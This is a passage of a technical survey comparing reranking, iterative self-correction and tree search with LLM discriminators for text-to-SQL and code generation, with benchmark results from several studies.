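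One of their examples is itself about SQL. An agent had to make a slow query faster without changing its result. In the correct trajectory, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the wrong one, it created a new database and never checked the result on the real one. The researchers had Gemini judge this pair 100 times:

| Scoring method | Correct one higher | Tie | Wrong one higher |
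|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating, 5-point scale | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average rating, 5-point scale | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average rating, 20-point scale | 77 | 0 | 23 |

With ties broken at random, the first method would be right 56 times on average. The finer scores therefore contain information that rounding had removed, but they also produce confident-looking errors where the coarse scale gave only ties.

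The researchers measured discrimination accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line. Using 20 rating tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 judgements instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Additional judgements helped less and less, because averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. The three criteria are that the trajectory meets the task's requirements, the output has the expected form, and the logs contain no signs of failure. Each criterion alone gave an accuracy between 75.2% and 76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%.

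For selection they used eight repetitions and all three criteria, with these results:

| Benchmark | Pool | Average single attempt | Selected | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 attempts by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 attempt by each of 3 models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

On Terminal-Bench, Kwok and colleagues captured 38% of the possible gain, but the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so their 3.4-point gain is about three tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the fair baseline is Claude Opus 4.5 alone, the best of the three models, which scored 76.8%. Selection adds 1.4 points, or seven issues out of 500, but requires running two more agents and making 72 judgements per issue. Because the benchmark's tests pass quite a few wrong patches, a lead of seven issues is weak evidence of better patches.

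The method helped far more when there was more room for improvement. A weaker agent made 20 attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. A single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time, and selection raised this to 67.4% when the discriminator compared every pair. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, so the researchers devised a tournament that needs fewer comparisons. It arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours, once in first position and once in second, to cancel any preference for either position. It then compares all the other candidates with a fixed set of leaders from that round. With one leader per task, the tournament used a fifth of the comparisons and still reached 65.8%.

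## A direct comparison of reranking, iterative correction and tree search

Trials with a fixed pool of candidates measure how well a discriminator selects, but not whether it would have gained more by guiding revisions. Testing that requires keeping the generator and discriminator the same and changing only the method. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen et al., 2024), the source of the prompts and correction loop used as examples earlier, makes this comparison. Its models are long out of date, but nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison with newer ones.

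### One generator and three methods

Every run used CodeLlama-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, to generate programs, and each method drew five samples at a time. Correction ran for up to ten rounds, stopping early if a score exceeded 0.99 or after three rounds without improvement. Tree search judged each unfinished program by its possible completions.

The test used 400 questions from Spider, 300 from BIRD and 500 from GSM8K. For the GSM8K questions, the generator wrote short Python programs that compute the answer. The SQL samples contain 100 questions from each difficulty level, which makes them harder than the full benchmarks. A third of the BIRD sample is "challenging", compared with 9.4% of the full development set, so the BIRD results here, including the 16.0% that greedy generation solved, are not comparable with those in other studies.

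### A discriminator with adjustable accuracy

To see how accurate a discriminator each method needs, Chen and colleagues simulated one whose accuracy they could set. With probability $\tau$ it returns the oracle score $s$, which measures how much a program's result overlaps with the reference result. Otherwise it returns $1-s$.

The inversion applies to each program separately, but it also gives an accuracy of $\tau$ on pairs. A correct program normally has an oracle score of 1. If the wrong program's score lies between 0 and 1, the correct one ranks higher exactly when its own score is not inverted, which has probability $\tau$. If the wrong program scores 0, the order is right with probability $\tau^2$ and the two tie with probability $2\tau(1-\tau)$. Counting ties as half gives

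$$\tau^2 + \tau(1-\tau) = \tau.$$

The accuracy of reranking rose linearly with $\tau$. On both SQL benchmarks, all three methods needed a $\tau$ of about 0.8 to beat greedy generation. Tree search did worse than the other two methods at 0.8 and below, but at 0.9 it improved sharply and began to beat them. Chen and colleagues conclude that correction and tree search both need a discriminator that is at least 90% accurate, but in the simulation that figure fits only tree search, because correction was usually indistinguishable from reranking until $\tau$ reached 1.0.

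Iterative correction does poorly partly because the simulation makes errors by inverting scores, and a loop that stops at a fixed score is very sensitive to such errors. Suppose all five first programs are wrong and share no cells with the reference result. At $\tau = 0.9$, each has a 10% chance of having its score inverted from 0 to 1. The chance that at least one of them scores 1 is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, and that score immediately ends the loop with a wrong program.

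With $\tau = 1$, the results were:

| Benchmark | Greedy generation | Reranking | Correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 62.3% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
| BIRD | 16.0% | 27.0% | 32.7% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K | 39.4% | 64.1% | 66.0% | 73.0% |

Correction and tree search could also return programs that were not in the first pool, which added about five points over reranking on Spider. Under McNemar's test, both methods improved significantly over reranking on Spider, but only correction did on BIRD, and neither did on GSM8K. The 73.0% on GSM8K comes from only 100 of the 500 problems because tree search was so slow.

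On BIRD, tree search did worse than correction even with a perfect discriminator. Correction solved 25 questions that tree search missed, and tree search solved 15 that correction missed, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). In 12 of the 25, though, tree search had picked the wrong unfinished query from several with equal scores. Such ties can occur early in a search, when no completion has matched the reference result and every step scores 0.

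### The same methods with real discriminators

Chen and colleagues then replaced the simulation with three language models as discriminators. CodeLlama-13B judged its own programs, so the correction loop was self-correction. The other two discriminators were GPT-3.5-Turbo and a copy of CodeLlama-13B that they fine-tuned on correct and wrong queries.

GPT-4-Turbo judged labelled pairs more accurately than all of these, scoring 76.5% on Spider, 76.2% on BIRD and 93.8% on GSM8K. It was left out of the full runs because of its cost, so the only discriminator that clearly passed 90% was never used to guide a search or a correction loop.

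Without execution information, every method that used a discriminator scored lower on Spider than greedy generation without one, which scored 62.3%. Reranking with the fine-tuned model came closest at 61.5%, while correction reached at most 52.7% and tree search 56.2%. On BIRD, greedy generation scored 16.0%. Reranking with GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 18.0% and correction with the same model reached 17.3%, but every other combination scored below greedy generation.

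Self-correction did worst on GSM8K, where CodeLlama-13B solved 39.7% of the problems with reranking and 10.2% with self-correction. When asked to fix a program, it often copied the old one and added an explanation in English, so the result was no longer valid Python. But the explanation reused words from the problem, which raised the score, so the broken version replaced the working one. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell less, from 47.0% with reranking to 37.0% with self-correction, partly because it sometimes gave the first program a score above 0.99, which ended the loop before a correction could break the program.

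The picture changed when the discriminators received execution information (a score of 0 for any failing program, and the first five rows of the result in the prompt):

| Benchmark | Discriminator | Accuracy on pairs | Reranking | Correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | CodeLlama-13B | 83.6% | 65.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| Spider | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 90.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
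| Spider | CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 88.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| BIRD | CodeLlama-13B | 79.6% | 21.0% | 24.3% | 22.7% |
| BIRD | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 89.2% | 22.3% | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| BIRD | CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 85.1% | 23.7% | 26.3% | 21.7% |

None of the gains over reranking is statistically significant. On Spider, reranking with the fine-tuned model reached 70.3%, within a point of what the perfect discriminator achieved with five samples, so it had little room to improve. To beat it, the other methods would have had to generate correct queries that were missing from the pool and then keep them.

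On BIRD, correction beat reranking with all three discriminators, by eight to ten questions out of 300. This agreement is suggestive, but the three results share the same questions and generator, so they are not independent. One would also expect correction to help most on BIRD, because the first pool so often contains no correct query.

On GSM8K, execution information reversed the collapse but otherwise made little difference. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, correction solved 48.4% of problems and reranking solved 47.6%. Tree search solved 51.0% of the 100 problems it was tested on.

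### What it is worth to check that a query runs

Most of the improvement on the SQL benchmarks came from the simplest part, the rule that a failing query scores 0. Chen and colleagues examined 50 BIRD pairs that CodeLlama-13B had judged wrongly without the rule, and in 25 of them the model had preferred a query that could not run. The rule alone raised CodeLlama-13B's accuracy on BIRD pairs from 49.4% to 78.8%, and also showing the model the queries' results added less than a point. The results helped GPT-3.5-Turbo more. Its accuracy on Spider pairs rose from 67.0% to 84.8% with the rule, and to 90.0% with the results as well.

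*When Reasoning Beats Scale* (Anjum, 2025) comes closest to a replication. It used the framework and labelled programs from the original study, with 400 Spider questions drawn in the same way, but tested only reranking. The results for its weakest discriminators show the effect of the rule alone. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, ranked 49.4% of pairs correctly without the rule, no better than chance, and 77.8% with it.

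If a share $x$ of the pairs contains a wrong query that fails to run, then the rule settles those pairs and a coin toss settles the rest, which gives an accuracy of

$$x + \frac{1-x}{2} = \frac{1+x}{2}.$$

An accuracy of 77.8% implies that $x$ is about 55%, so more than half the pairs in this test set were easy enough to decide using the database.

Two differences account for the apparent contradiction with Richardson's result for GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, where whether a query ran and returned rows had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. First, GPT-4o-mini is a newer generator and probably writes fewer queries that fail. Second, he scored only the most frequent of eight queries for each question. Errors such as a misspelt column tend to differ from sample to sample, so a query that the generator writes repeatedly is less likely to contain one. Choosing the most frequent query had therefore probably removed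 most of the failures before he applied the check.

A reranker gets the whole pool, including the slips. GradeSQL's execution heuristic, which also penalizes empty results, gives a rough estimate of how much the check helps a reranker with a more recent generator. With two candidates on BIRD, the heuristic gained 0.97 points, while a perfect discriminator would have gained 4.95. By the two-sample formula, that is an accuracy of about 60% on pairs, so $x$ is about 20%. The check still takes almost no compute and still helps, but it now improves on random guessing by about ten points, whereas it raised the accuracy of CodeLlama's judges by almost thirty.

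### How the loop lost correct queries

To find out why iterative correction and tree search did no better than reranking, Chen and colleagues examined every question that reranking got right and either of the other methods got wrong in the runs that used the fine-tuned discriminator with execution information. They classed a failure as a discrimination error if a wrong program had outscored a correct one, and as an exploration error if the method had never found a correct program.

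On Spider, iterative correction failed on 37 questions that reranking solved. Eight were exploration errors and 29 were discrimination errors. In 15 of those 29, the loop found the correct query but later replaced it with a wrong one, because the discriminator scored the correct query too low to stop the loop and then scored the wrong one higher.

On Spider, reranking solved 281 of the 400 questions and correction solved 272. Correction missed 37 that reranking solved, so it must have solved 28 that reranking missed. Some of this turnover is luck, because both methods sample at random. But if the correction loop had kept the 15 correct queries it discarded, it would have solved 287 questions, or 71.8%, and beaten reranking. Its revisions were useful, but poor judgement afterwards cancelled the benefit. On BIRD, by the same arithmetic, correction missed 17 questions that reranking solved and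 solved 25 that reranking missed.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that experiments that use the answer key to decide when to stop a loop may overstate the benefit of correction by more than researchers had assumed, because this stopping rule prevents these replacements.

Tree search made a different kind of mistake. When an unfinished query containing an error received a high score, the search continued with that query and hardly tried alternatives. Of the 28 Spider questions that reranking got right and tree search got wrong, 17 were discrimination errors. On BIRD, 12 of 24 were. More exploration, such as through more samples per step or looser stopping rules, could reduce the remaining errors. But Chen and colleagues point out that it would also take longer and would expose the discriminator to more unfamiliar wrong programs, which it might overrate.

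### Testing the 90% rule

The results with real discriminators do not fit the threshold. GPT-3.5-Turbo was 90.0% accurate on Spider pairs, yet with it, correction got only two more questions right than reranking. The largest gain from correction was 3.3 points on BIRD, with a discriminator that was 79.6% accurate, the lowest in that part of the table.

Accuracy on pairs didn't predict which discriminator would rerank best. The fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B was slightly less accurate on Spider pairs than GPT-3.5-Turbo but solved 3.3 percentage points more of the questions. Anjum found a similar reversal without execution information. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 ranked 51.3% of the pairs correctly, compared with 58.4% for CodeLlama-13B. In reranking, the reasoning model scored 56.0% and CodeLlama-13B scored 54.0%, but that difference is only eight questions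 and could be chance. The pair figures are also subject to sampling error. Spider supplied only 409 pairs, so the 90.0% has a margin of error of about three points either way.

But there are deeper reasons why accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to what happens in a loop.

Most importantly, the fixed pairs are too easy. If the database can decide about 55% of them, the model's errors must all fall in the remaining 45%, where both queries run. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 10% error rate over all pairs then becomes about 22% on these, an accuracy of only about 78%. These are the comparisons that matter in a loop, because once the loop holds a query that runs, a revision that fails to run scores 0 and can't replace it.

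The pairs also came from the generator's first attempts, whereas the loop compares revisions of the highest-scoring program so far, many of which will be near misses or rewordings. A full loop can judge 55 programs, while reranking judges five once. Because the loop keeps only the winner, one overrated query in any of its ten rounds is enough to displace a correct one.

The stopping rule depends on the size of a score as well as the order of two scores. Anjum reports each discriminator's F1 score, which measures how well it sorts single programs into correct and wrong. Five of the six models, from TinyLlama to CodeLlama-13B, had exactly the same F1, as happens when models put every program into the same class. CodeLlama-13B could rank pairs a little better than chance, but its scores were no use for deciding when to stop a loop.

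The simulated errors also differ from real ones. The simulation decides independently each time whether to invert a score, so an overrated program may get a fair score the next time. A language model tends to overrate the same mistake every time, and the generator may repeat that mistake in each revision. But a real discriminator might not give a hopeless program a perfect score, as the simulation does one time in ten at $\tau = 0.9$. The experiment did not measure which effect is larger, so 90% could be too strict or too lenient for real discriminators.

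The simulated trend is still credible. All three methods improved with better judgement, and iterative correction and tree search, which act on many judgements in a row, suffered most from bad ones. But the 90% requirement comes from simulating one pattern of errors with one generator, and a discriminator's accuracy on a set of labelled pairs is not enough to show that it meets that requirement.

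### The cost in time

With the fine-tuned discriminator and execution information, one BIRD question took 16 seconds with reranking, 85 seconds with correction and 266 seconds with tree search. Across all the discriminators on BIRD, tree search was only three to ten times slower than correction, although Chen and colleagues write that it is at least 10 to 20 times slower than both other methods. Their figure fits the comparison with reranking.

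Much of tree search's time goes to completing unfinished programs just so that the discriminator can judge them. The researchers tried skipping this step in preliminary tests and found that language models struggle to judge unfinished programs. Execution information made tree search up to 142 seconds faster per question by eliminating failing programs early. But a single query on a large BIRD database could run for more than ten minutes, so the researchers fetched only five rows and stopped any query after 60 seconds.

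A more accurate discriminator can make correction slower. On Spider, raising $\tau$ from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the average number of rounds from 1.3 to 1.7 and the time per question from 21.5 to 27.9 seconds. An inaccurate discriminator often ends the loop too soon, either by giving a wrong program a very high score or by failing to score an improved program higher.

The comparison gave each method the same number of samples per step, so the total computation differed. In 85 seconds, reranking could have drawn and judged about 25 programs instead of five. Correction did not significantly beat reranking even with five times as much time, so giving both methods the same time would probably have made correction look worse, at least on Spider.

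### Newer models, the same question

Guo, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Agentic Workflows*, ran a smaller comparison of this kind with four newer models on the 500 questions of BIRD Mini-Dev. In their basic workflow, the model writes one query and rewrites it if it fails to run or returns nothing. One extension runs this workflow five times and takes a majority vote, with a language model choosing if there is no majority. Another passes the result of the query to a model that gives feedback and can ask for a revision. Execution accuracy was:

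| Model | One query | Five queries and a vote | Feedback and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59.8% | 59.4% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.0% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| o4-mini | 61.4% | 62.6% | 59.4% |

Feedback and revision made all four models less accurate and slower, with GPT-4o's time per question rising from 18 to 28 seconds. Generating five queries and taking a vote helped only o4-mini. Guo and colleagues call the feedback step the most effective extension, but they base this on a more lenient measure that gives partial credit, and some of the scores they quote in the text are higher than those in their results table. With feedback, GPT-4o's score on that measure rises from 64.4 to 65.0 in the text but falls to 60.7 in the table.

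Most of these differences amount to a handful of questions, on a benchmark where about half the questions have faults. Even without the extensions, the single query gets repaired if it fails to run, so the extensions could only help with queries that run but are wrong, which CodeLlama's judges also had trouble with. Better instructions helped more than the extensions did, since telling o4-mini how to break a question into parts raised its accuracy from 51.6% to 61.0% before any of them were added.

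Several recent SQL systems focus on selection. *JudgeSQL* (2025) reports gaps of 10 to 20 points between choosing at random, choosing by a simple rule and choosing perfectly, and calls selection the central bottleneck. It trains a discriminator to reason about candidates before judging them. The selector in *Agentar-Scale-SQL* is also a reasoning model, and it reads the candidates' results. It was trained by reinforcement learning on 8,500 examples, with a reward of 1 for each correct choice and 0 otherwise. *ReToolSQL* (2026), by contrast, uses no learned selector. It samples 16 queries, discards those that fail or return nothing, and takes a majority vote on the rest.

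### Tree search after 2024

Newer systems that generate SQL still use tree search, but differently. Most use Monte Carlo tree search, which records how well each branch has done and directs most further attempts to the promising branches and some to the neglected ones. An attempt that runs from the starting point to a finished query is called a rollout.

*Alpha-SQL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the discriminator. The steps in its tree include rephrasing the question, choosing tables, finding values to filter by, writing the query and revising it. When a rollout reaches a finished query, the generator samples five more queries, and the reward is the share of them that return the same result as the finished query. After 24 rollouts, the system runs all the finished queries and returns one that gives the most common result. The tree search builds a varied pool of candidates, and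 agreement between query results replaces the discriminator both in guiding the search and in choosing the final query.

On 147 BIRD questions, Alpha-SQL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 47.6% to 64.6%. The baseline was a single direct answer, so the gain combines the effects of the tree, the extra samples, the vote and a separate search for relevant database values. Li and colleagues did not test the same number of ordinary samples with the same vote. On the full development set, Alpha-SQL scored 66.8% with this model. In the GradeSQL experiments, OmniSQL-7B, a model of the same size trained for SQL, scored 66.95% with 32 ordinary samples and a majority vote.

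*MCTS-SQL* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses tree search to repair queries. The system first writes one query and starts a search only if that query fails to run or a language model judges it wrong, so no search takes place if the model wrongly accepts the first query. In each rollout, the model criticizes a query, rewrites it and scores the new version. The system returns the highest-scoring version.

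With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a very small generator, accuracy on BIRD was 14.7% for a single answer and 40.7% for the full system. Without the search it was 16.8%, so the search accounts for most of the gain. A large part of that gain came from fixing mistakes that are easy to detect. Bad syntax, wrong columns and misread schemas made up 42% of the errors before the search and 13% afterwards. Ambiguous questions and complicated joins remained difficult. These results agree with the older finding that execution information accounts for much of the improvement when the generator is weak.

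More rollouts did not help, as five, six and seven all gave between 40.5% and 40.7%. The time per question rose from 0.63 seconds for a single answer to 6.12 seconds, or 2.84 seconds if the system reused its work on the unchanging parts of the prompt. The full system wrote or processed about eleven times as many tokens as a single answer, and Yuan and colleagues did not report how well reranking would have done with that many tokens.

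*SQL-o1* (2025) is closest to the original idea. It searches over partial SQL queries, scores each one with a reward that the generator computes, and adds a reward for the execution result once the query is complete.

In *CA-SQL*, Petullo and Xue (2026) argue that tree search explores too little because all the branches from one point come from the same prompt. In their test, 20 samples from one fixed prompt at a temperature of 1.0 (a fairly random setting) were 68% distinct. Shuffling the order of tables and columns raised this to 77%, and giving each sample a different selection of tables and columns raised it to 91%. A more varied set of queries may still lack a correct one, but their system did better than MCTS-SQL on BIRD's challenging questions (51.7% against 45.8%, both with GPT-4o-mini). It did worse over all questions (61.1% against 63.2%). Wide exploration seems to help on hard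 questions and to waste effort, or even reduce accuracy, on easy ones.

Evidence on very large search budgets comes from mathematics. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that search guided by a discriminator starts well ahead of repeated sampling but loses its lead as the number of samples grows. In one case, sampling overtook the search at four samples and led by about 20 points at 32. The problem was worse on harder questions. A likely reason is that the search abandons branches with low scores, so once the discriminator rejects the right path, the search continues only along wrong ones, whereas each independent sample starts from the beginning.

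Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, trace a similar decline to the search rule. They tested Llama2-7B on GSM8K with a value network, a model trained to estimate whether an unfinished solution will end correctly. Standard tree search solved 56.7% of the problems with 6,000 to 8,000 tokens per problem, but only 53.6% with 16,000 to 18,000. The search kept returning to a few steps and ignored alternatives that might have been better. They replaced the rule for the first choice with one that divides the budget evenly among the candidates, drops the worse half, and repeats this until one remains. With the same generator and value network, accuracy then rose from 55.1% at the smallest budget to 58.4% at the largest.

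Tree search also clearly beat reranking in their results. On Game24, where the task is to combine four numbers into 24, choosing the best of 32 complete solutions with the value network gave 54.1%, using 2,500 tokens. Standard tree search with a similar budget gave 84.3%. On GSM8K the advantage was much smaller, 56.0% against 53.4%, though tree search needed fewer tokens. The value network had learned to judge unfinished solutions, so the search could score a branch before completing it. The untrained models in the study by Chen and colleagues could not judge unfinished solutions well. Neither Alpha-SQL nor MCTS-SQL has a comparable network for unfinished queries, and it may be harder to train one for SQL, where a wrong join in an early clause can look reasonable until the query is complete.

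## Correction guided only by the model's own judgement

A loop that corrects SQL usually has no test to run, so it relies on a model to judge whether each query is correct. If the model accepts a wrong query, the loop ends with that query, and if it rejects a correct query, the loop may replace it with a wrong one.

*From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) reports how well a language model judged queries in a system for questions about road crashes. Of 297 queries that ran without an error, the model accepted 33 of the 55 wrong ones and rejected 17 of the 242 correct ones. When the same judge guided a correction loop over all 300 questions, the loop fixed two wrong answers and made two correct ones wrong, so accuracy stayed at 80.7%.

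Repairing only queries that fail to run is safer, because none of them can be correct. In *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026), this added 1.2 to 3.7 points on BIRD for most models. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the number of final queries that failed to run fell from 116 to 24, but accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, or about 26 questions. Most of the queries that the model got running were therefore still wrong, and they no longer produced an error that would reveal this.

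### A sensible critique that breaks a correct query

Take the question about customers with both 'On Road' and 'Shipped' as order status, and suppose that Savannah has placed a second order, which has also shipped. The INTERSECT query still correctly returns only George. A model that reviews it might write this critique (invented here):

> The query compares customer names, but names are not unique. If two customers share a name and each has a different one of the two statuses, the query returns that name by mistake. The query should group by customer_id and require both statuses.

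The critique is accurate, although no two customers in this database share a name. The generator follows the advice and writes:

```sql
SELECT c.customer_name FROM customers AS c
  JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
  WHERE o.order_status IN ('On Road', 'Shipped')
  GROUP BY c.customer_id, c.customer_name
  HAVING COUNT(*) = 2;
```

This query counts orders instead of distinct statuses. Savannah has two shipped orders, so the query returns Savannah as well as George. The result looks plausible because it has the right column, no duplicates and only real customers. A second review that checks whether the query now groups by customer number would probably accept it, and the loop would end with a wrong answer. Changing the last line to `HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT o.order_status) = 2` would have avoided the mistake.

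Real critiques are often worse than this one because they add requirements that are not in the question. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) analyses 148 queries that a deployed judge flagged as wrong but the consensus label marked as matching the question. In 58% of these, the judge invented a constraint. In 27% it objected to the handling of missing values, and in 14% it required a limit on the number of rows (the categories overlap).

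A revision can introduce an error even when the critique is correct. *Post-SQLFix* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a query for the district of the account associated with order 33333. The model added a missing join but silently dropped the condition on the order number, so the new query ran and returned the district for every account. The paper's system can catch this error without judging whether the query is correct, because it compares the query's structure before and after each repair and rejects an edit that removes a condition without permission.

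How many correct queries a method breaks depends heavily on how many queries it changes. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) describes a method that rewrote every query and broke 8.1% of the correct ones. A rule-based method that changed only queries likely to be wrong made 78 repairs and broke four queries.

### Self-Debugging and its results on Spider

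When Chen and colleagues introduced Self-Debugging in 2023, they wanted to know whether a model judges a query better after explaining it. They compared the full method with a simpler one in which the model gives only a verdict and then tries to fix whatever it has called wrong. Accuracy on Spider's development questions was:

| Feedback | Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
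| No correction | 81.3% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 64.7% |
| Verdict only | 81.3% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.9% |
| Explanation and verdict | 84.1% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 64.9% |

Of the four models, only Codex improved clearly on SQL. It gained 2.8 points, or about 29 questions out of 1,034, and only when it explained its queries. On the hardest questions it gained nine points. GPT-4 gained about four questions overall. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is tuned to work without examples and so made less use of the worked examples in the prompt.

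The successful repairs mostly fixed small errors. Wrong conditions in the WHERE clause accounted for 26% of them, a missing DISTINCT for 17%, and wrong joins for 14%. Nearly all the benefit came in the first round, and later rounds changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points.

Chen and colleagues also tested Python problems from MBPP without letting the model run anything. Codex fell from 61.4% to 57.6% with a verdict alone, a net loss of 19 problems out of 500. From the same baseline, it rose to 64.4% with an explanation and to 66.2% when it wrote out, line by line, what the program would do on an example. GPT-4 rose from 72.8% to 76.4% with the same kind of trace. So a model can sometimes improve its programs without outside information. But these are net changes, and a gain of three points could mean 15 repairs and no broken programs, or 40 repairs and 25 broken programs.

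### A stopping rule that uses the answer

Other self-correction methods of that time reported much larger gains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced several of these gains to the stopping rule. The earlier experiments had compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop as soon as they matched. Huang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on Self-Debugging, repeated the experiments with and without this help. They used GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and allowed at most two rounds:

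| Model and benchmark | First answer | Stops when correct | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

With this stopping rule, accuracy can only rise, and on multiple-choice questions it can rise through guessing alone. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so after a wrong first answer, two random guesses among the remaining four will include the right one half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that the loop reached.

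When GPT-3.5 had to judge its own answers, it lost almost half its accuracy on CommonSenseQA. The prompt probably contributed, because it was an instruction to find problems with the answer, and the other options often looked plausible. Huang and colleagues tried three prompts with more neutral wording on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none of them improved on the accuracy of the first answers on either benchmark. Some of GPT-4-Turbo's losses, though, were only one question out of 200.

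Huang and colleagues also found that leaving part of the task out of the first prompt can inflate the gain from self-correction. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences that used 20 to 30 given words. Self-correction raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the requirement to include all of them was clear only in the feedback step. When the researchers put this requirement in the first prompt, the model used 81.8% of the words without correction and 75.1% after self-correction. An SQL experiment would have the same flaw if the critic saw column descriptions that the generator had not.

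The experiments used 2023 models and tested reasoning rather than programming. Evidence from code is similar but less uniform. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), models revised their HumanEval programs when an uncertainty estimate suggested a mistake, and accuracy fell by 3.2 to 9.7 points in every configuration. A single round of SQL self-correction barely changed accuracy in Richardson's test, and the loops in the tree-search study overwrote correct queries they had already found.

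### One model reviews another's code

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, used much stronger models and counted how many programs review fixed and how many it broke. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each solution then went to one of the two models for a single review. The reviewer saw the problem and the solution, couldn't run anything, and had to return either the original program or a changed one.

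| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before | Solved after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures without any outside information, so the 2023 paper's title no longer holds as a general rule. All the changes in the table are statistically significant except Claude's review of its own work. Claude may have had little to gain because it had already checked its work while writing. It took 86 seconds per problem, compared with 38 for GPT-5.5. Some of the repairs were trivial, including one in which the reviewer only removed formatting marks that had kept the evaluation software from reading the program.

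The reviewers that made programs worse often replaced a working design. GPT-5.5, for instance, discarded a working sorted list and wrote a version with a different data structure, which failed. Helpful reviews tended to keep the structure and change one faulty detail. Xiang and colleagues base this on reading selected cases and didn't count rewrites. They also point out that their prompt always requires a complete program, with no earlier step in which the reviewer decides whether a change is needed.

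In this kind of review, the reviewer is partly making a second attempt at the problem. With Claude's reviews, GPT-5.5 solved 104 problems, almost as many as the 106 that Claude solved alone. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 30% of the failures and broke 12% of the successes. If those rates stayed the same over many rounds, the formula for repeated revision, $Br/(Br+Ad)$, gives a final accuracy of 71%, which is what GPT-5.5 achieves on its own. The 30% comes from only three fixes in ten failures, too few for a reliable rate, but the direction is plausible. Claude alone also solved two more problems than the best pairing in the table, GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer, and cost $0.23 per problem instead of $0.44.

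### Using past mistakes to correct SQL

One way to give a critic more to go on is to show it earlier mistakes and their corrections. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Memo-SQL*, collected such pairs from BIRD's training questions. Their system writes nine queries for each new question. A critic examines each one and suggests changes, a second prompt makes them, and this repeats for up to three rounds. A majority vote then picks the final query. On BIRD, they compared several ways of correcting:

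| Correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.4% |
| Critique without examples | 66.6% |
| With the four most similar past mistakes | 67.5% |
| With past mistakes chosen at random | 67.6% |
| With similar mistakes of different types | 68.5% |

Critique without examples gained about three questions out of 1,534. Examples helped more, but similar examples did no better than random ones until the researchers removed those that repeated the same types of error. The differences between rows are small, although each figure is an average of three runs. The table can't show how many correct queries the critic broke, because the vote can still choose a correct query after some are broken. For example, if revision breaks two of nine correct queries, the other seven still win the vote.

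Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, count broken queries explicitly and design the method to avoid them. MIRA corrects queries for a database that already has a history of wrong queries with confirmed corrections. It works in these steps:

1. Split each past correction into separate repairs, and store each with a description of the error it fixes.
2. For a new query, retrieve stored repairs whose question or SQL structure is similar.
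3. Have a model check, with the help of facts from the database, whether the new query really contains the same error.
4. Apply only the repairs that pass this check, and leave the rest of the query alone.
5. Keep the original if the new version fails to run or returns the same result.

In the paper's illustration, a past correction removed duplicate customers, left out customers without orders, and restricted the list to active customers. The new query's only problem is duplicates. A model that copied the whole correction would also remove customers who belong in the answer.

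Liu and colleagues tested MIRA on 1,785 queries from three SQL systems, of which 1,130 were correct at the start and 655 wrong. Every method in the comparison used GPT-5 for at least part of the work, and none could see the reference query:

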